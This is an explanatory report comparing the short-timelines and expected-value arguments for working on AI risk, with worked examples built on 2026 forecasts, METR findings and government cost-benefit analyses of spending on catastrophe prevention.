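# Why work on AI risk: short timelines and expected value under uncertainty

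## Two reasons to work on AI risk

Work on AI risk aims to make it less likely that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. It covers technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, efforts to change law and company policy, and recruiting and funding people who do either. People who prioritize this work over other causes mostly give one of two reasons. One is that AI able to transform the world will probably arrive within a few years. The other is that even an uncertain or modest chance of catastrophe justifies work now, because so much is at stake. Many people hold both views and never need to separate them, since both can lead to the same job or donation. The difference matters when someone has to choose between kinds of work, or when a forecast date passes and such AI has not arrived.

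Ruth and Tomas are two invented people who both work full-time on AI risk at the end of 2026. Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030. Tomas thinks there is a 10% chance that it will arrive within twenty years. Should they be doing different work today? If two years pass and nothing transformative happens, should either of them change course? The answers depend on a few terms that people in the field use fairly precisely.

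### Transformative AI, timelines, expected value and leverage

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, used the term from 2016 for AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*). In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at the point where AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. Ord chose this point because it matters most for planning. People usually want their plans to pay off before it, and events are likely to disrupt plans that mature later. Two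 related terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people. Writers define these terms differently, so two forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same milestone.

In this report, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, people often reduce it to one year, usually the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and this loses most of the information. Ord divides the distribution of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI early, by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On those numbers, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have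 a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5, even though no buyer will ever receive £5. The same reasoning explains why people prepare for things that will probably not happen. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but the mayor should not act as if that were certain.

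Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, 2026) uses the word this way. A detailed plan for reducing risk with today's techniques has the most leverage if AI comes soon. Outreach to high-school students has very little leverage in that case, and much more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045.

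### The premises

The short-timelines argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. (Shared)
2. Work done now can make that catastrophe less likely. (Shared)
3. Transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years, which leaves little time for the work. (Different)

Conclusion: people who can do this work should give it priority now.

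The expected-value argument keeps the first two premises and the conclusion, and replaces the third.

1. Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. (Shared)
2. Work done now can make that catastrophe less likely. (Shared)
3. The chance that the work averts a catastrophe, multiplied by what is at stake, comes to more than the same effort would achieve elsewhere, even if that chance is uncertain and small. (Different)

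Conclusion: people who can do this work should give it priority now.

The third premise of the short-timelines argument is a forecast. Evidence about AI progress can directly support or undermine it, and in a few years everyone will know whether it was right. The corresponding premise of the expected-value argument is a comparison that combines a probability, an estimate of how much the work helps, a judgement of what the future is worth, and a rule that people should choose by multiplying these together. Someone could accept all of the numbers and still reject the rule. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the idea that makes this premise persuasive, which is that the possible catastrophes are so large that cutting their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value.

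In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell sets a low bar for the probability the expected-value argument needs. He starts from the claim that superintelligence is a matter of time and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He argues that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and that even a 1% chance within ten is enough to make the risk credible and near. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he says he generally assumes the odds of a global catastrophe this century are pretty low, and he asks for more than trivial but less than maximal resources. He doesn't ask anyone to put AI ahead of every other cause, and a reader can accept his conclusions while doubting that stronger claim.

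Anyone who denies a premise that both arguments share rejects both at once, as a commenter on Chappell's essay did. The commenter put the chance of superintelligence in any one decade far below 1%, but added that even a 1% chance would not justify the work, because nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist. Chappell defended the probability but said he did not know enough to comment on the usefulness of safety research. Both arguments depend on the second premise, that the available work does some good, and no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can establish it.

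### One formula for both arguments

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared safety work aimed at AI that comes within two decades with work aimed at AI that comes in the five decades after that. For each case he multiplied the probability of facing the problem by the probability that a little extra work would solve it. With more than two periods, the same idea becomes a sum:

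Value of a piece of work = Σ P(t) × G(t)

Here the timeline P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives on date t, the leverage G(t) is the good the work does if it arrives then, and Σ means the sum over all dates.

Ruth and Tomas can now compare two projects. One tests current AI systems for dangerous behaviour and gives results within months. The other trains new researchers and produces benefits only after four years. The figures below are invented, and each unit of good stands for the same small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

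| Arrival | Ruth's probability | Tomas's probability | Good done by testing | Good done by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 0 |
| 2031–2036 | 20% | 3% | 5 | 8 |
| 2037–2046 | 15% | 5% | 2 | 12 |
| Later or never | 15% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

For Ruth, testing is worth (0.50 × 10) + (0.20 × 5) + (0.15 × 2) = 6.3 units and training is worth 3.4. For Tomas, testing is worth 0.45 and training 0.84. So today Ruth should test and Tomas should train. The zeros in the bottom row are a simplification, and a large one for Tomas, who puts most of his probability there. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar simplification when he leaves out AI that takes longer than about seventy years, reasoning that current work probably matters less in that case.

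Suppose two years pass without transformative AI, and neither Ruth nor Tomas learns anything else. This lowers Ruth's forecast much more than Tomas's. Ruth had spread her 50% evenly over four years, so a quarter of her total probability lay in the two years that passed. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 drops from 50% to 33%. If the good done in each period stays the same, testing is now worth about 5.1 units to her and training about 4.5, close enough that a small change in her guesses would reverse the choice. Tomas had spread his 10% evenly over twenty years, so only one percentage point lay in those two years. His chance of arrival by 2046 is now about 9%, and he ranks the projects as before.

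The two arguments are therefore logically compatible. Ruth's forecast enters the calculation as the 50% in the top row, and a short timeline is a distribution with much of its probability on early dates. But a short timeline cannot justify the work by itself. If nothing Ruth could do before 2030 would help, the top row would contribute zero however likely early arrival was, and she would do better to aim at later dates.

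The sum doesn't show how AI risk compares with other causes. Tomas's best project scores less than a seventh of Ruth's, and whether 0.84 units is better than a career in, say, malaria control depends on what a unit is worth. Cotton-Barratt avoids this question by comparing only kinds of work on existential risk, because he sees no good way to weigh such work against more ordinary goods. The expected-value argument needs an answer, and so does the short-timelines argument if it is meant to show that AI should come first.

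In practice, people combine the two reasons. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues first that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that there is a window in which to influence it before laws and norms settle. But the charity also calls the shift a bet that might not pay off, and defends it as right "in expectation". A later footnote gives AGI a higher chance of arriving in 2030–2035 than by 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The strategy stayed in place when the forecast changed, as one would expect if the case for it had never depended entirely on AGI probably arriving within a few years.

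### Believing in short timelines and acting on them

Suppose Tomas notices that hardly anyone is preparing for AI to arrive before 2031, and concludes that testing would do 40 units of good in that period instead of 10. The expected value of testing rises from 0.45 to 1.05, above the 0.84 for training. He should switch to testing, even though he still thinks there is only a 2% chance that AI arrives that early.

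Cotton-Barratt took this position in 2015, when by his account almost everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come late than soon. He argued that the field might still be putting too little work into early scenarios. Many people will have the chance to work on a risk that comes late, but only people around now can work on one that comes early, and extra work tends to achieve more where there is less of it. He also saw that people would resist this, because if someone rightly gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it, the effort will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases.

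Delaney gives a more recent version in *What timelines to act on*, which separates the question of which timelines are likely from the question of where people can have most impact. He thinks the reasons for aiming early are a bit stronger, and tentatively suggests acting on 30th-percentile timelines, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance of arrival. For Ruth that date falls in the first half of 2029, well before her median at the end of 2030. For Tomas it falls after 2046, so the same rule would keep him on slow projects. Delaney presents the rule as a simplification, and says that in theory people should weight their impact in each timeline by its likelihood, as the formula does.

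A person can also have reason to plan for longer timelines while thinking short ones just as likely. If Ruth were a student with no relevant skills, her testing might do a fifth of the good in the table, making it worth about 1.3 units. She should then spend the next four years on training, even though she thinks it as likely as not that AI will arrive before she finishes. Delaney therefore wants staff at leading AI companies to focus on very short timelines and high-school students to focus on longer ones, even if they agree about when AI will arrive. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, likewise says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official have such different leverage.

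Treating the median as a deadline hides all this. Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, imagines someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each later year. With a deadline at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree exactly equal five years with it. If a distribution replaces the deadline, getting the degree is slightly better. If work also does more good when AI comes early, as Levin guesses, getting the degree is worse, even though the forecast hasn't changed. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complains in *Enough about AI timelines* that people abandon promising projects because the best returns might not come until 2029. She says they forget the good such a project does along the way and the possibility that AI arrives after the median.

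Ord distinguishes hedging against AI arriving early from going further and betting on it. Hedging means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would warrant, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means making success depend on early arrival. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little, and worries that specialists in AI risk may have gone from hedging to betting, though he says he can't see enough of their work to be sure.

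### An argument that does not depend on the date

Some people who work on AI risk rely on neither of these reasons. The timing-independent argument is that advanced AI will very probably be disastrous whenever anyone builds it, so the date matters little to the case for acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the date is hard to predict and don't try to predict it, much as the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first would be ready in six years. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, leaves the date open from a year or two to about two decades, yet puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments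 intervene aggressively and soon. With a probability that high, the argument doesn't need to multiply a small probability by an enormous stake. But it does need the stronger premise that advanced AI very probably will be disastrous, while the other two arguments need only that it could be. The date still matters in practice because it determines how long anyone has to secure the halt to development that MIRI wants.

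## The argument from short timelines

Ruth puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 50%. To justify giving up everything slow and starting to test models, she needs four more assumptions, which people tend to leave out in conversation: that recent progress is good evidence about the next few years, that the milestone in her forecast is the one at which a catastrophe could happen, that useful work has to pay off before then, and that slower plans lose so much value under this deadline that she should drop them.

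### From recent progress to a date

Much of the case for short timelines comes from trends in what AI can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a guess made in January that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had already reached about 12 hours, and the guess looked much too conservative.

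Anyone who extends this trend assumes that the test will keep measuring the ability that matters. METR's test already had too few tasks long enough to challenge the newest model, so the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, relied on time horizons in the spring. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's change was partly a judgement call. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this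 to one year because a new model impressed him.

By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in this method, since nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

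The starting figure of 2 is a compromise. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put their own uplift at 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest credible value. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, the same calculation takes nearly nine doublings and gives spring 2030, two years later.

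### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts moved again in November, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

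If that is right, the researchers must be going much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, so better algorithms must. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling output takes nine times the labour. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

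Faster researchers build better AI, which could speed them up further. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this loop gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that nothing else starts to hold research back. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the report alarming but accepts that a bottleneck could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong.

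Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible readings. So the finding is strong evidence that something changed at one company, but much weaker evidence about how fast the whole field will move in 2027.

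The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

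They calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. They could not determine why the model was wrong. An error of that size is a reason to widen the new forecast as well as to move it earlier. Their methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about its own work, so errors in those inputs would make several of the dates wrong at once.

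Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

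### Who expects what

Forecasts from late 2026 differ less than they appear to, because they predict the dates of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The last row below shows the result.

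| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, early 2025, in Forethought | AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
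| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, in Forethought | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord, 2026, in Forethought | AI that could take over if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, in Forethought | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

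The experts behind the last row also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is close to what transformative AI means. The 2050 figure therefore doesn't mean that they expect nothing dramatic before then. They also answered before the autumn's evidence, and their short-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert expected the best model to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. On the other hand, the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it pushes the median to the late 2050s.

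The milestone in an argument about catastrophe has to be one at which AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that no longer needs human programmers has not reached that point. Ruth needs a further premise to get from an Automated Coder to a threat to humanity, about takeoff, the speed at which automated research would produce far more capable AI. Takeoff could be slower than the date of the first milestone suggests. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs after accounting for the time it takes to train a new model before an improved algorithm becomes useful.

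Some warnings don't name a specific milestone. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, Ma (2026) reported in September that Amodei and Coxon both thought something terrifying could happen within months. That may turn out to be true, but it is too vague to plan around or to check afterwards.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution of possible timelines. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that equally smart and informed people who disagree are the ones seeing things clearly, though between equals that happens about half the time. The experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI summarized in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

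Even Kokotajlo's forecast was broad when Ord wrote, earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years.

No single number summarizes a distribution like that. The most likely year in Kokotajlo's was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was four years away, which Ord thinks almost everyone will take to mean between three and five. But Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25.

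A late median can also hide a substantial chance of early arrival. Ord's median is twelve years away, but he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Two people who share his forecast could seem to disagree if one says that AI might transform the world in a few years and the other says that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few, even though both statements fit the forecast.

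Ord's argument is about the width of a forecast more than its centre. The AI Futures Project's November figures are far earlier than his, but a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 still leaves a 35–65% chance that it comes later. His argument is weaker when one side of a disagreement has seen evidence that the other hasn't. METR's team read material at Anthropic that the spring survey panel never saw, so the two groups are not equally informed on this question, and their disagreement gives each of them less reason to be unsure.

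### Can the evidence justify a narrower forecast?

Outsiders have to rely on public evidence. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks how much confidence that evidence can support. He thinks people working on existential risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI capable of rapid, open-ended self-improvement would exist by 2029.

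Benson-Tilsen tries to spell out the reasoning behind forecasts like Demski's: AI keeps learning to do new tasks, and although it may still do much worse on truly novel or creative ones, current research will soon fix that. He says this reasoning rests on a hidden assumption, which may vary from person to person. Some may think AI has been succeeding at increasingly creative work and will continue to. Others may think AI doesn't have to be creative as long as it helps human researchers build something that is. He wants to know what justifies either belief. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have only a few so far.

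Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that AI learns mostly from data that people produce, so human level is a natural place for progress to stall. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

Demski then gave a better argument, based on how training has changed. A model that imitates human writing can at best match it. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as a good answer. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check raises the limit again, because it no longer depends on human judgement. AI companies had made both changes within about four years, and he saw no reason for them to stop there. He also pointed out that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, and that AI could still have basic weaknesses when it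 becomes good enough to take over the research.

Demski's second argument is stronger because it explains why the trend might continue, though it supports continued progress better than it supports 2029 in particular. The debate predates the models of 2026, and Benson-Tilsen's evidence that AI does poorly on novel problems is now much weaker. METR's findings also support the idea that AI can speed up researchers before it matches their creativity. They are weaker evidence that AI's successes will keep spreading to creative work, since many of the tasks had clear answers. Demski himself admitted that his median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and only years away after talking to Kokotajlo, which suggests that the arguments don't settle the date.

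### From a date to a deadline

Even if Ruth's forecast is right, it gives her a deadline only if her work has to take effect before the milestone. That seems true of research on controlling the first very capable systems, but is less clear for other work. A plan can be worth something even if transformative AI disrupts it. If the milestone is early, such as the Automated Coder, some of the most useful research may come afterwards, when people can study the systems they are worried about.

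The date can also move. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or substantially slow down, and governments to follow with an international agreement. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei says that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, or research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If Ruth treated 2030 as fixed, she would overlook work meant to delay it.

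A firm deadline doesn't rule out every slow plan either. If a project produces results at the end of 2030 and is worthless if transformative AI comes first, it keeps half its value on Ruth's forecast, so it has to be more than twice as good as a project with immediate results. For a project that produces results at the start of 2028, the AI Futures Project's figures for expert-level AI imply that it has to be more than about 1.5 to 3 times as good. Ord would discount a five-year project by only a fifth, which is partly why he defends some slow work. A forecast can supply these discounts, but not the value of the slow project before discounting. Some people drop slow plans because of leverage instead, which is a separate question from the date.

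### How "short" and "long" have changed meaning

In a 2025 essay, which Ord summarizes for Forethought, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observed that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with short timelines typically expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would come in the next thirty years, or perhaps even this century. Today, short timelines mean something like Amodei's five years or less, and many people known for long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Over a five-year period, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five.

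By the older standard, Ord's median of 2038 and Erdil's of 2045 would both count as short. People who expected AI in ten to twenty years used to argue that preparation should start immediately because it could take a long time, whereas people now cite short timelines as a reason to abandon preparation that takes a long time. Someone who now expects AI in fifteen years and concludes that it is too early to work on the risks is drawing a conclusion that used to go with an expected wait of thirty years or more.

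## The argument from expected value

Tomas gives transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, so he can't justify his work by saying that it is about to arrive. He has to show that the risk is large enough, and cheap enough to reduce, to be worth the effort anyway. For a whole society, the calculation has four terms:

Net benefit = (probability of catastrophe × share of that risk the effort removes × value at stake) − cost

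### One country's decision

Suppose the government of a country of 100 million people is deciding whether to spend $5 billion a year on AI risk for the next twenty years. Every figure in this example is an assumption. The 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in that time comes from Tomas's forecast. Suppose that if it does arrive, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 1%. Suppose also that the programme cuts this risk by 5%, from 1% to 0.95%. On average, that saves 50,000 of the country's people. If the government values each life at $10 million, the benefit is $500 billion, five times the $100 billion cost.

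Ruth gives transformative AI an 85% chance of arriving within the same twenty years. If we use her forecast and keep the other assumptions the same, the benefit is more than 42 times the cost. Her short timeline makes the case much stronger, but the programme also passes the cost-benefit test on Tomas's forecast.

The table below starts from Tomas's case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternatives | Benefit per dollar under the alternatives |
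|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within twenty years | 1% | 0.1% or 10% | $0.50 or $50 |
| Share of the risk removed | 5% | 0.05% or 20% | $0.05 or $20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million or $15 million | $2.50 or $7.50 |
| Total cost | $100 billion | $200 billion or $50 billion | $2.50 or $10 |
| Lives counted | 100 million citizens | 100 trillion future people | $5 million |

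Because the terms multiply, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the value of a life, and the term with the widest range of defensible values affects the result most. For someone who counts only people alive today, that term is the share of the risk removed, followed by the probability. But the last row outweighs all the others. It assumes that if humanity survives, 10 billion people will live in each century for the next million years, and that their lives matter as much as those of people alive now. Whether to accept these assumptions depends on views about ethics and the far future, and very little on AI.

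### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley run a calculation of this kind for the United States, using the cost-benefit rules that its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. The agencies find out how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If people typically pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

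Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these are about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They list measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. On average, this would save 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start, gets the benefit only after ten years and discounts it at 7% a year, the value falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With figures they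 consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of this argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. But the package covers three dangers, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of its cost, so a reader could accept the result and still doubt that the AI part is worth funding. On their most cautious figures, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a much smaller reduction than 0.1 points, but nobody has measured whether the work would achieve it.

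In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend on reducing that risk before another dollar stops being worth it. He points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

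In his baseline, Jones assumes a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He also assumes that people care only about themselves. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. He then varies the assumptions one by one.

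| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger five years away | 16.9% |
| Danger twenty years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

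The date matters less than the short-timelines argument might suggest. Moving the danger from twenty years away to five raises the best annual spending from 10.2% to 16.9%, but total spending is higher in the twenty-year case because it continues for four times as long. Jones holds the risk at 1% in both cases, so only the date differs. More effective work can also justify a smaller budget, because it removes most of the avoidable risk sooner.

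Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. So the model strongly supports spending a lot if the risk and the effect of spending on it are both reasonably large, but not if either is tiny.

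Both analyses favour more spending, but their estimates of how much risk it would remove differ by a factor of ten. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 1.4% of one year's US GDP and removes about 5% of the risk over the decade. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would remove about 0.5%. Neither estimate is based on a record of what safety work has achieved.

Passing a government's cost-benefit test is also easier than beating every other use of the money. In the example, the programme spends $2 million for each citizen it saves. If it protects all 8 billion people alive today equally, the cost falls to $25,000 per life. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should still choose the other cause. With Ruth's forecast, the cost is about $2,900 per life, and AI risk becomes the better choice. For people who count only the present generation, then, whether AI risk is the best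 cause or only a good one can depend on how short the timeline is.

### Counting everyone who might live later

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* are the standard statements of the version of the argument that counts future generations. In Shulman and Thornley's summary of its best-known form, the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. Extinction would therefore be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive.

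In the example, counting 100 trillion future people raises the average number of lives saved to 50 billion, and the other terms then hardly matter. A programme that cut the risk by only one in a billion would still save 100,000 lives on average, twice the original figure for the country's own citizens. Some people take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Pascal's mugging is the problem of whether to act on such tiny probabilities.

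Many people reject the idea that it would be a terrible loss if future generations never existed, but their views seem to depend on what they have in mind. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The figure was 50% among people asked to think about the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This suggests that the longtermist premise is closer to ordinary opinion than it sounds, though agreeing that extinction is uniquely bad doesn't commit anyone to multiplying by 100 trillion.

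Shulman and Thornley mainly object that the argument proves too much. A government that followed it consistently would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It would build sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilization, and pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that were only slightly dangerous.

They also think going this far would gain little, because measures against the same risk make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research might halve the first chance, and an early-warning system might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the second to the first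 would remove only another quarter of a point. So if the cheap measures come first, the expensive ones remove less risk.

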